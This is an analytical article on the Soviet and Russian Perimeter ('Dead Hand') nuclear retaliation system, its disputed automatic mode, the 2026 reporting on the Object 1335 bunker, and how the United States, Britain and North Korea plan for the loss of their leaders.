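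Yarynich gave Nicholas Thompson, an editor at *Wired* magazine, a slightly different account of the middle of the sequence. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009), officials first had to turn on the system, which then scanned continuously with seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. It tried to contact the leaders only after the sensors had detected an attack. Thompson's own article also described a fail-safe feature in this fail-deadly design. If the line to the General Staff still worked, and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed with no further sign of attack, the system would shut down, on the assumption that somebody who could order a counterattack was still alive.

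Requiring several conditions at once protects against an earthquake, which shakes the ground but leaves the leaders alive, and against a broken cable, which cuts them off without an explosion. It offers much less protection against a single event that meets both conditions, such as an accidentally launched missile that destroys the Kremlin and the General Staff's command post. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have chosen not to answer a single explosion, presumably because they would have treated it as an accident. In this case they would be dead, and the officers at the reserve post would have to show the same restraint with less information and every condition on their checklist met.

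### The authority to retaliate and the channel for the order

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* treats this sequence as two separate arrangements. Steps 1 to 5 are rules about who may order retaliation, and when. Perimeter comes in only at step 6, as one of several reserve channels that can carry an order. Popular accounts tend to call the whole sequence Perimeter, or the Dead Hand.

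Each arrangement can operate without the other. A reserve command post that had met all the conditions and still had a working radio link to the missiles could order retaliation without launching a command rocket. The central command post can also launch the rockets, so leaders who were alive but had lost their normal communications could use Perimeter as a sturdy backup transmitter for their own order, with no dead hand involved.

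The distinction matters because the channel is highly automatic whoever gives the order. A crew whose missile left its silo without any action on their part would reasonably call the launch automatic, even if an officer hundreds of miles away had just decided on it. Blair wrote that the system could bypass weapons commanders in the field completely and that even truck-mounted missiles would fire on a signal from the rockets. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't establish whether a person has to act at step 5.

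Writers may also put the crucial officers in different places because they confuse the two arrangements. Hoffman described three or four officers in a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow. Blair described a radio bunker at Chekhov, 40 miles south of the capital. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, places three duty officers beneath the Ural Mountains in 1985. The Soviet Union did begin building a heavily fortified reserve command post inside Yamantau Mountain in the Urals, but it was apparently still unfinished in 1997. More than one of these descriptions might be right, because the post that decides on retaliation could be many miles from the post that launches command rockets.

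### The rejected automatic version

Soviet designers worked on at least two ways of taking the person out of step 5. One was a timer that acted as a dead man's switch in the strict sense. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the original plan let the supreme commander activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. The command rockets would then take off unless Perimeter's command post received an order to stop within a certain period. The commander could cancel the launch after learning that the alarm was false, but the rockets would take off if he was killed before he could send the order.

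The other design relied on sensors. Viktor Surikov, the former deputy director of a Soviet missile research institute, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed it. Seismic, light and radiation detectors would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate.

A sensor trigger fires falsely if its detectors mistake something else for a nuclear attack, while a timer does so if the order to stop does not arrive, for example because a cable has been severed or a frequency jammed. As a hypothetical example, suppose leaders activated the timer after a false alarm and the order to stop had a 99 percent chance of getting through. The risk of an all-out launch would be 1 percent. If they did this ten times, the overall risk would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 percent. When Soviet officials decided how to deploy Perimeter, they considered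 that the sequence might prove impossible to stop once it had begun, and by all indications they never installed the timer version.

Surikov presented his sensor design to his director, Iurii Mozzhorin, and to Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary responsible for military industry, and both approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, evidently after Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff on 6 September 1984. If so, the automatic trigger was still under consideration about four months before Perimeter went on duty. Surikov said that nobody ever built the trigger.

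Oleg Belyakov, a Central Committee official who dealt with the defence industry, still supported the idea. He complained in a memorandum that a scheme for fully automatic retaliation, which the Soviet Union would have announced to its adversary, was not getting the attention it deserved. Podvig describes the same idea from Soviet documents of the 1980s. Leaders would have switched on the automatic mode during a "threatening period" and told the other side, presumably to discourage a decapitation strike. He concludes that the idea did not have enough support in the leadership.

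Belyakov's complaint is among the best evidence that the automatic system did not exist when he wrote. He was addressing Soviet officials in private, so he had no foreign audience to frighten or reassure, and he would have had little reason to ask them to pay attention to a system already running.

His scheme also met several of the conditions for an automatic threat to deter. The adversary would know about it, and because leaders would switch it on only in a crisis, false triggers would be a danger for days or weeks instead of years. But the announcement would have come during that crisis, when even an ordinary move to high alert can look like a willingness to use nuclear weapons. That is why the supreme commander was probably supposed to approve such a move personally. An American president who heard then that Soviet missiles were now under automatic control might have been deterred, or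 might have thought the Soviet Union was about to strike.

### Witnesses who disagree

Several people who held senior Soviet posts or worked on Perimeter have described the system, but they contradict one another on the main point.

| Witness | What he was in a position to know | What he said about automatic launch |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, 1992 | Deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, responsible for control systems | In place: sensors would launch all surviving missiles, but only after activation in a crisis |
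| Vitalii Kataev, 1993 | Central Committee official for strategic arms | Operational by the early 1980s, with manual activation in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Designer of the sensor trigger | Designed, then rejected and never built |
| Andrian Danilevich, 1992 | Assistant to the chief of the General Staff for doctrine and strategy | Explored, then halted as too dangerous and unreliable |
| Valery Yarynich, 2009 | Communications specialist who worked on Perimeter in 1984 | Officers in a bunker make the final decision |

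Korobushin's statement is the strongest evidence for an automatic system, because his job covered this equipment. When his interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that the system was not on. But according to Surikov, Korobushin advised Akhromeev to reject the automatic trigger. The two men's accounts seem incompatible unless they were talking about different things.

Korobushin may have been describing the sensors and the rockets, both of which existed, and leaving out the officers between them. The record of his interview doesn't settle this, because it is an English summary prepared from notes of a conversation in Russian, and it shifts tense from "Right now we have a system in place" to what the system "would have been triggered by". He may also have enjoyed the effect on his American visitor. He made the claim when asked about PD-59, the directive that had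 made the Soviet leadership a target, and he began his answer by saying that the directive would have been futile.

Kataev's support for Korobushin is weaker evidence than it seems. Hines and colleagues tried to interview people separately to keep them from influencing one another's answers, but they interviewed Korobushin in Kataev's office, and Kataev joined in before giving his own account the following year. Kataev's dating is also doubtful, because he said the system was operational by the early 1980s, but Perimeter did not go on duty until January 1985.

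Surikov had no obvious motive for saying that his own design had failed. He may not have known what the General Staff later did with someone else's design, but Danilevich, who worked for its chief, was better placed to know, and he agreed that the Soviet Union had dropped the idea. Burr and Savranskaya point out that all these interviews suffer from the passage of time and selective memory. The interviewers still thought them valuable, partly because written records rarely explain why someone made a decision.

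The published accounts by Western researchers are less independent of one another than their number suggests. Hoffman's book names Yarynich as someone who had worked on Perimeter, and Thompson spoke to him at length. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* and several other reports from 2009 summarize Thompson. Podvig cites Yarynich in his book and his recent paper. When these writers agree that an officer had to make the final decision, they may partly be repeating one retired colonel. Yarynich was well informed, but he worked on the system only in its last phase and specialized in communications, so he probably knew more about the channel than about the instructions in the bunker.

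Sources of any kind are scarce, and talking about Perimeter seemed risky even decades later. Thompson reported that Yarynich feared for his safety, and that a Soviet official who had discussed the system with Americans died after a mysterious fall down a staircase. Documents are therefore an important check on the witnesses, but they can be hard to date. Podvig (2021) translated an undated note on mobile missiles from Kataev's papers, now at the Hoover Institution in California, and thought it was probably from around 1990 but possibly from as early as 1988.

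Blair's 1993 article seems to directly contradict Yarynich. Blair wrote that the Soviet scheme allowed "thousands of nuclear warheads to be launched automatically" if the top commanders were dead. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had confirmed key details. The Americans could presumably confirm details about the two missiles they had tracked, but it is less clear how they would have known what went on inside a Soviet bunker.

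Blair's article did mention a small team that had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures", while everything else was automatic. In Hoffman's account, officers checked whether the system was on, whether communications with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and whether there was seismic or other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three were true, they were free to launch. Both accounts could describe the same room, but Blair took the officers to be part of the machinery, while Hoffman called them a "human firewall". By 2007 Blair was speaking of "semi-automatic" retaliation, according to the journalist Ron Rosenbaum.

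On balance, the evidence suggests that the Soviet Union designed an automatic mode but decided against it, and that Perimeter as deployed required a person to act before the rockets launched. How much that person was supposed to think about the decision is much less certain. Hoffman's book, in a passage quoted in The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, refers to "relatively junior duty officers" in underground bunkers, cut off from the outside world. Such officers might have refused to launch, or they might equally have gone through the checklist as they had in every drill. An attacker estimating the chance of retaliation could not have known which they would do.

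The 2001 chapter also suggests that a guaranteed launch may have been one of the functions reserved for the unfinished command centre in the Urals.

### A secret deterrent

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, although it would have had to disclose the system to convince American leaders that a decapitation strike would fail. According to Hoffman, Americans knew nothing of it until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) quotes Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when Perimeter was under development, who told Thompson that he had never heard about it from his own side. By contrast, American officials leaked the threat in PD-59, which Perimeter answered, to make sure that Soviet leaders knew about it.

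The developers who spoke to Thompson said Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders as well as American ones. A leader warned of incoming missiles has a few minutes to choose. If he launches on a false warning, he has started a nuclear war, but if he waits and the warning is true, he may die before he can retaliate. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, knowing that somebody else could retaliate if he was killed. Alexander Zheleznyakov, whom Thompson quoted, said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

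A small model shows how this could work. Let *w* be the probability the leader assigns to the warning being true, *R* the value he places on retaliating against a real attack, *K* the cost of starting a war by mistake, and *r* the chance that retaliation will still happen if he waits. Launching at once gains him (1 − *r*) × *R* if the attack is real, because it makes retaliation certain, and costs him *K* if it is not. He will launch at once when:

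*w* > *K* / (*K* + (1 − *r*) × *R*)

Suppose *K* and *R* are both 100. If waiting leaves only a 10 percent chance of retaliation, he will launch once he is about 53 percent sure that the attack is real. If Perimeter raises that chance to 90 percent, he will hold back until he is about 91 percent sure. He would therefore launch on a warning he thought 70 percent likely to be true in the first case, but wait in the second.

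This calculation does not depend on what the United States believes. The condition that an adversary must know about a deterrent therefore does not apply, because Perimeter changes the behaviour of the Soviet leader, who already knows about it. But he does have to trust it. If he thought that the rockets would fail or that the officers in the bunker would lose their nerve, his estimate of *r* would stay low and he would be as quick to launch as before.

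The argument also assumes that he wants to launch early in order to retaliate. Some Soviet officials wanted to launch early for another reason, to destroy American missiles before they left their silos. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first if an attack seemed imminent, because the people who understood the Soviet systems did not believe the systems could survive an attack and respond. Perimeter would have eased their doubts about communications, but it would not have limited the damage from American missiles that a prompt launch might have destroyed on the ground.

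Sources disagree about how strongly Soviet leaders were tempted to launch early. Korobushin said that his main objective had been a control system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy missiles, and that an order from Moscow reached every launch site in only 13 seconds. Podvig argues that the leadership normally expected to wait for explosions on Soviet territory and was under no pressure to use its missiles before losing them. Alexei Kosygin, prime minister until 1980, would not even let officials discuss launching on warning, according to Soviet witnesses cited by Burr and Savranskaya. The leaders had more need of Perimeter if Korobushin is right, because on Podvig's account it mostly supported a habit of waiting that they already had.

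The developers' story calls for some caution, since people who have built a doomsday system have an interest in remembering it as a force for peace. But it does fit the design. The procedure let a leader authorise retaliation in advance without ordering it, and Hoffman, too, describes Perimeter as a way for a leader to pass on a decision he would otherwise have had to make in six to ten minutes. Even the rejected timer version let him cancel after a false alarm. However, a leader who finds it easy to switch the system on will probably do so more often, and each time the Soviet Union would have depended on the sensors, the communications and a few officers underground to avoid a false trigger. Perimeter was not yet on duty in September 1983, when an early-warning satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, so nobody can say whether it would have made that night safer.

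Even a secret Perimeter was worth having because it could restrain Soviet leaders, but that does not explain the secrecy. A leader would have been just as willing to wait if the Americans had known about the system, and the Americans would have had less reason to attempt a decapitation strike. Yarynich thought that keeping it secret was a mistake. Hoffman told Daily Kos that he had no proof of the reason, but he suspected that Soviet officials feared the United States would target Perimeter if it found out. That is plausible for a system with a limited number of command posts and rockets. Korobushin said that the rockets sat in silos built to withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, more than twice the figure he gave for ordinary Soviet missiles, so their designers had certainly considered an attack on them.

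The secrecy around Perimeter may have been part of a broader Soviet silence about nuclear command. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union never tried to explain even the basic principles of its command system to the United States, including the emphasis on waiting and the precautions against decapitation. He doubts that it would have succeeded. When the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, Americans were very sceptical and still saw its missile programme as an attempt to gain the ability to strike first. If Moscow had announced that hidden rockets and bunkers would ensure retaliation for an attack on its leaders, Americans might have been just as sceptical, or they might have taken it as confirmation that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war.

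## What procurement records and military writings show about Perimeter today

Russia has been less consistent about secrecy than the Soviet Union was. Its commanders have publicly confirmed that Perimeter exists, and its defence ministry ordered supplies for a nuclear command bunker through a public database. On 26 September 2026, Danwatch, *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, used those orders to describe the bunker, Object 1335, which lies under Mount Kosvinsky Kamen (not Yamantau) in the northern Urals. They concluded that Russia had brought Perimeter back into service. Their evidence for the building work is strong, but the claim that it can now launch by itself comes from a retired general.

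### The investigation of Object 1335

Danwatch spent many months of 2024 copying more than two million documents from the database. The Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access, so the journalists used computer scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The collection includes hundreds of original floor plans of missile bases across Russia. The journalists also studied satellite images, interviewed former soldiers from the base and read Russian military publications.

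The journalists know a great deal about what the army bought but much less about what it installed, because they had very little evidence from inside the mountain. *Rusia ar moderniza un buncăr nuclear secret din Urali* (Dima, 2026) reports that Danwatch found hundreds of photographs of the military unit on the surface, but only one that seemed to come from the complex itself. One former soldier said the tunnels were so extensive that buses ran through them.

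From 2018 the ministry's construction directorate placed thousands of orders for the site, including toilets, reflective vests, safes, electromagnetic locks and infrared sensors. News outlets that retold the story give different totals. The Insider reports about 20,000 tonnes of steel, while the Greek site Newsbeast reports 24,000. The figures below are Danwatch's own, as listed in *Mrtvá ruka*, a Czech summary on volny.centrum.cz.

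| Item | Amount ordered, 2018–2024 |
|---|---|
| Steel | At least 22,000 tonnes |
| Cement | More than 56,500 tonnes |
| Electric cable | About 600 kilometres |
| Liquid fuel | 3.2 million litres |
| Ventilation units | 182 |
| Heavy machines | 95 |
| Electrical substations | 21 |

Construction engineer Per Goltermann of the Technical University of Denmark estimated that the cement would make about 150,000 cubic metres of concrete, enough for a building of 30 to 40 storeys. His estimate implies roughly 377 kilograms of cement per cubic metre, which is ordinary for structural concrete. The Insider gives his estimate as 150,000 square metres of surface, which is harder to check against the amount of cement.

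The documents mention at least 24 underground chambers. The main exit and the emergency exit are about 2.5 kilometres apart. Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021, and the ministry bought 361 kilometres of cable in 2020, about 60 percent of Danwatch's total. In satellite images, the journalists saw work on six new entrances. The ministry also bought cooling equipment with a capacity of about 5 megawatts in 2019. According to the Ukrainian site LB.ua, the journalists suggested that it might remove heat from communications and computing equipment running around the clock. The cooling equipment is one of the few clues to what the bunker contains, but it is indirect, because any deep and crowded bunker needs cooling.

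A poster on the history of military unit 20003, which operates Object 1335, gives better evidence of what the site is for. The Dossier Center found a photograph of the poster, and Podvig published a translation. Designers first proposed a command post with "absolute" protection between 1975 and 1980. In 1981 engineers measured the conductivity of the rock and confirmed that radio signals pass through it unusually well, which a post with deeply buried antennas needs. They were planning a backup central command post for the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. Construction began in 1982 and, according to the poster, continues to the present day.

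### Whether Russia revived anything

Danwatch reported that military analysts had believed for decades that Object 1335 was dormant. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear arms control specialist at Stanford, told Danwatch that the simplest explanation for the work was that Russia was putting the Dead Hand back into operation. Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei*, a Romanian version of the article, adds that Lewis said his sources inside and outside Russia had confirmed this. Andy Weber, who oversaw nuclear defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, agreed. He thought the project made sense because Putin had always been "very paranoid" about decapitation strikes.

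Podvig replied on 30 September that nobody can reactivate the Dead Hand, "since it has never been deactivated". He accepts that Russia recently completed a significant upgrade to the bunker, but sees no sign that it changed the basic principles of Russian nuclear command. He still regards Perimeter as a communications system, and Object 1335 as one of many reserve command posts, some of them airborne. He sees no paranoia in the project either, because every nuclear force needs a command system that can survive an attack.

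Earlier public statements support him. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He described a communications system whose rockets could carry the launch command to launchers if the direct link to them failed. According to the Russian news outlet RBC, Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said in a 2018 interview that Perimeter was still working and that Russia had modernised it. Lewis's unnamed sources may know something that these officers left out.

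The best evidence for a revival is a 2025 article by a Colonel Y. Andreyev. According to The Insider, he wrote that Object 1335 went on combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation. In 2022, V.G. Khalin, the retired major general who later wrote about automatic retaliation, had described work at the site to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty. The two articles suggest that the army was bringing a new control system into service. They don't establish that the old one had stopped working, since an army can test new equipment while still relying on the old. The ministry was still ordering supplies in 2024, so the site evidently went on duty before the builders had finished.

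Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence studies at the Norwegian staff college, also thinks that Russia has modernised Perimeter, but he sees the work mainly as protection. He said that Russia had to dig deeper because the United States had used bunker-busting bombs against deep facilities in Iran. Those strikes cannot have prompted a project that began in 2018, but the bombs are older than that, and Russian planners knew about them.

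### Khalin's claim of an automatic mode

Khalin helped develop the original Perimeter and worked on modernising it from 2005 to 2010. He claimed in *Veteran Missileman*, a newspaper for former members of the missile forces, that Russia's leaders now had the technical means to retaliate "both in automated and in automatic mode". In automatic mode, the officer in the bunker would no longer make the final decision.

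The procurement records cannot show whether an officer or a circuit takes the final step in a launch, because an order for cable looks the same either way. They prove that Russia built and equipped a large command bunker, and the poster identifies it as a command post of the missile forces. The bunker's link to Perimeter depends more heavily on the officers' articles, and the claim that Perimeter has an automatic mode depends on Khalin's word.

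His account deserves some weight because he knew the equipment at first hand, and many of his readers had served in the missile forces and could have spotted a gross error. But his work on the modernisation ended 13 years before the site went on combat duty, and he may have wanted to emphasise his own achievement. He also presumably knew that foreigners might read him. Most importantly, an engineer is more likely to know what a system can do than what orders its operators have received. In 2026 he wrote of a "technical capability" for an automatic strike. The Insider's Russian edition quotes the original word as *vozmozhnost*, which can mean either "capability" or "possibility". Neither meaning implies that Russia's leaders have used the automatic mode or decided when they would.

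Podvig does not dispute the capability but says that it is not entirely new and "existed back in the 1980s as well". This seems to conflict with his 2006 statement that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". He may have been writing about the command rockets in 2006 and about the command posts that order their launch in 2026. To make the launch order automatic, engineers would in principle only have to connect the signal confirming an attack to the launch key at a command post.

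He also thinks the difference between the two modes is small in a bunker like this one. If the operators' job is to issue the order when a red light comes on, he asks, "does it really matter how the key is turned?" The answer depends on how often an operator would refuse. Replacing an operator who would obey a false signal 99 times out of 100 with a circuit barely changes the risk of a mistaken launch, but replacing one who would refuse half the time doubles it.

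Podvig describes a case in which officers did use their judgement. The missile forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake, and only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness. The others recognised the error. Khodorkovsky places the incident in the 1970s. It is reassuring about Soviet officers, but they had good reason to doubt a surprising order in peacetime. An officer under Kosvinsky Kamen who had lost contact with Moscow, and whose sensors were registering explosions, would have far less reason to hesitate.

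Podvig is more worried about an earlier stage, when people assess the early-warning data and decide whether to issue the preliminary command. Machines already do much of this work. If the leaders simply act on what their screens display, a false alarm may lead them to give the bunker its authority to retaliate. The remaining safeguard is then the requirement to detect nuclear explosions.

### Whether Russia would still wait for the first explosions

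That requirement has a documented Soviet origin. In 2019 Podvig published two handwritten notes on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s, had written them in a copy of Podvig's book to correct its terminology. Soviet planners distinguished three kinds of strike:

- *Vstrechnyy udar* is a launch on warning, before any enemy warhead has landed.
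- *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* is a launch under attack, after some warheads have landed and while the attack is still going on.
- *Otvetnyy udar* is retaliation after riding out the attack, which was the primary option.

Writers often translate the second term as "launch on warning". Podvig considers this a mistake because, according to Khromov, the order for such a strike could follow "only after first nuclear explosions" on the attacked country's territory. Engineers began hardening missiles for such a strike only in the early 1980s, so that they could fly through the effects of nuclear blasts. Khromov said the programme cost as much as the hardened silos of the previous decade.

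If Russia has kept this rule, a system in Khalin's automatic mode would also wait for explosions, so a faulty radar or satellite could not start a launch without them. But Khromov, who died in 2007, was describing Soviet practice. Podvig's short answer on whether Russia can now launch on warning was "we don't really know". Putin had described a scenario in an interview that sounded like launch on warning, but Podvig was sceptical. Russia's investment in new radars and satellites had not changed its geography, he argued, and enemy missiles could still arrive before its leaders had time to decide.

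### Signals to the West

A threat deters only those who know about it, so Russia has a reason to talk about Perimeter. In November 2020, when purchases for Object 1335 were near their peak, Putin told his commanders that much depended on whether the control systems could survive and keep working in combat. According to the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV, he also spoke of creating an "absolutely protected" control post for the strategic nuclear forces.

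In July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, mentioned the Dead Hand while quarrelling with President Trump on social media. Trump had said that Medvedev was entering dangerous territory. Medvedev replied that Trump should remember films about the walking dead, and how dangerous the "dead hand" could be even if it did not exist in nature. Trump then announced that he was moving American nuclear submarines. His response shows that references to the Dead Hand can form part of a real confrontation, but not whether he thought Russia had an automatic system. Medvedev had not said how the system worked or what would trigger it.

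iDNES.cz's *Objekt 1335. Rusové obnovili bunkr soudného dne* reports that some experts think the ministry deliberately advertised its construction tenders as a signal to the West. Danwatch had difficulty reaching the database, which counts against this view unless the authorities changed their minds. Routine purchasing would explain the records just as well. They include orders for taps, which the ministry had little need to publish if it wanted to frighten the Pentagon.

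Official Russian newspapers have since publicized the story further. On 27 September 2026, Marina Esina reported Danwatch's findings in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* without disputing them. She added that AI software decides whether to launch the command rockets, and that leaders can instead set Perimeter on a timer. She gave no source for either claim, and the timer resembles the version Soviet officials rejected.

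On 14 October Nikolai Kozin wrote about the West's "growing panic" in *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*, the Russian parliament's newspaper. He repeated Karakaev's 2011 confirmation and quoted Yarynich's account, in which launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in the bunker. Two official newspapers had therefore published incompatible accounts, less than three weeks apart, of whether a person makes the final decision. The Kremlin did not reply to the journalists' questions.

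Uncertainty about whether Perimeter has an automatic mode may benefit Russia, because even a rumour of one might deter an attacker. But an attacker who fears that the Object 1335 bunker can retaliate by itself could have a stronger reason to destroy it first.

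## How other nuclear states prepare for the loss of their leaders

The United States, Britain and North Korea have all planned for an attack that kills their leaders. Their plans rely on survivors, and there is no public evidence that any of the three has built a machine that launches by itself. Comparing these plans with Perimeter helps to show whether a state needs to automate the decision.

### American successors, aircraft and rockets

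The United States first tries to make sure it always has a president. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes the legal order of succession, which runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the members of the cabinet. Since 1980, one person in the line of succession has stayed away whenever all the others gather in one place, as for the State of the Union address. A 1987 directive from President Reagan clarified that "president", in the rules on nuclear command, includes anyone who legally succeeds to the office.

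A successor also needs a command post. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), two kinds of aircraft would take over if an attack destroyed the main command centres on the ground. The E-4B stands in for the command centre at the Pentagon. The air force moves its E-4Bs between randomly chosen bases and keeps one ready to take off within minutes. The E-6B stands in for the headquarters of Strategic Command in Nebraska. It can pass the president's order to submarines, bombers and missile crews, and can launch land-based missiles itself if their underground control centres are out of action. In April 2017, the control system of an E-6 over the Pacific launched an unarmed missile from California, and *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) includes a photograph of an officer on board monitoring the missile during the launch.

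Until 1991 the United States also had command rockets, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which Lewis and Tertrais call technically comparable to Perimeter. These rockets could transmit a launch order, but they did not determine who would give it if the president was dead. For several decades the United States relied on authority delegated in advance to solve that problem.

### Launch authority given in advance

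In April 1956, President Eisenhower gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions in 1959. According to Burr's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001), a few top commanders could respond with nuclear weapons to a major attack on US territory or on large US forces abroad if they had no time to consult the president or could not reach him. Their authority lapsed as soon as they could communicate with him or a successor.

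Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording because he feared that officers might assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". He also limited what they could attack. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published a 1964 summary of these limits by McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser. Commanders could act on their own only against military targets, such as incoming bombers, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas. If Soviet strategic forces struck the United States and the president could not be found, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to attack Soviet territory. A commander whose forces came under attack overseas could use nuclear weapons against the attackers but could not automatically extend the war to the Soviet Union.

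Losing contact with Washington was poor evidence of a decapitation strike, however. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the RAND Corporation, later reported that the Pacific Command in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day. Its commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had passed his authority on to officers below him, who regularly lost contact with Hawaii. Eisenhower had insisted in 1958 that commanders should not delegate this authority without his specific approval. The instructions required both an attack and a loss of contact, but contact failed so often that an officer's mistaken belief that an attack had begun might have been enough for him to use nuclear weapons.

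According to Knight-Boyle, Bundy warned President Kennedy in January 1961 that a commander who could not reach him might answer a large Soviet military move by starting "the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place.

By 1964 the orders had the code name Furtherance and contained a provision that comes closer to a dead hand than anything else in the American record. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, found that if the president died or disappeared during an attack, the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Because this applied whichever country had carried out the attack, the United States could have struck a country that had done nothing, as Kahn's doomsday machine could.

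In October 1968, Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the orders. According to the National Security Archive's copy of the meeting record, Defense Secretary Clark Clifford explained that Furtherance existed to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, told the president that the existing version "was dangerous". Under the new orders, commanders could make a limited response against the country responsible, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Johnson approved them the next day. The Joint Chiefs could leave part of the definition of a "limited response" to the commanders, whereas engineers making the same change to a machine would have had to define it in code.

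The government kept this secret. When Barry Goldwater raised the subject in the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that any commander had such authority, and he did not correct the record when Bundy advised him to. Soviet leaders may have guessed the truth or learned it from spies, but the secrecy weakened the deterrent, as it later did with Perimeter.

Later presidents narrowed the authority. The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, kept a limited version until 1992. He could use only low-yield defensive weapons over the two countries' own territory or waters, and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Knight-Boyle treats this as the last formal delegation to end. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told her that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications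 had also reduced the need for delegation.

Some doubt remains about whether the practice has ended. *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a 1998 *Los Angeles Times* article, cites unnamed sources who said that some elements survived, and Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not settle the matter. Even the old orders are not fully public. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains a sentence about what the head of Strategic Air Command should do if a nuclear attack had occurred and he could not reach the Joint Chiefs, but censors have removed the end of it.

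### Britain's letters of last resort

Soon after taking office, each British prime minister handwrites identical letters of instruction to the captains of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles. Each letter stays in a safe on board. The captain opens it only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the British state and killed both the prime minister and the person designated to decide in the prime minister's place. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

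The historian Peter Hennessy, who has interviewed former prime ministers and naval officers, has described how a captain would reach that conclusion. The captain would listen for naval signals and work through a series of checks, reportedly including whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The full list is secret. No single missing signal would be enough, since a transmitter or the submarine's own receiver can fail.

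The contents of the letters are secret too, but Hennessy has described four likely instructions to the captain: retaliate, do not retaliate, use his own judgement, or place the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia, if that ally still exists. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, told Hennessy that he would have used the weapons if it had come to that, but would never have forgiven himself.

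A British prime minister can therefore decide privately not to retaliate while the enemy still fears retaliation, as a rational leader in Kavka's paradox might want to do. The uncertainty need not weaken deterrence much. Suppose an attacker thinks the four instructions are equally likely, that a captain left to his own judgement would fire half the time, and that an ally never would. The attacker would then put the chance of retaliation at 37.5 percent (25 percent from an order to retaliate and 12.5 percent from the captain's judgement), far above the 5 percent threshold in the earlier example.

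This method works because submarines can wait. An enemy knows where land-based missile silos are, so a government that fears losing its missiles has an incentive to launch within minutes. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol since 1969, and a captain whom the enemy cannot find loses little by taking hours or days to check whether his country still exists. A ten-minute false alarm at a command centre ashore could pass without him hearing of it.

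But the captain and his crew must also be physically able to fire without help from the shore. Lewis and Tertrais name the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as countries known to lock their weapons with codes; their list does not include Britain. A captain could in principle persuade enough of his crew to launch without authority. The submarine is also a single point of failure if it is the only one at sea. An enemy that could track it might sink it, along with the letter, before or during an attack.

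### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea publicly threatens automatic nuclear retaliation in a law its parliament passed on 8 September 2022. The state news agency published the law the next day as *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated*. It gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear weapons, except when the system through which he exercises that authority is attacked. If hostile forces put the command system "in danger", "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

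This North Korean trigger is much looser than Perimeter's. It requires only that an attack endanger the command system, even if the attack is non-nuclear and Kim is still alive. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* summarises the law's separate list of grounds for using nuclear weapons, which goes further and includes an "imminent" attack on the nuclear command body.

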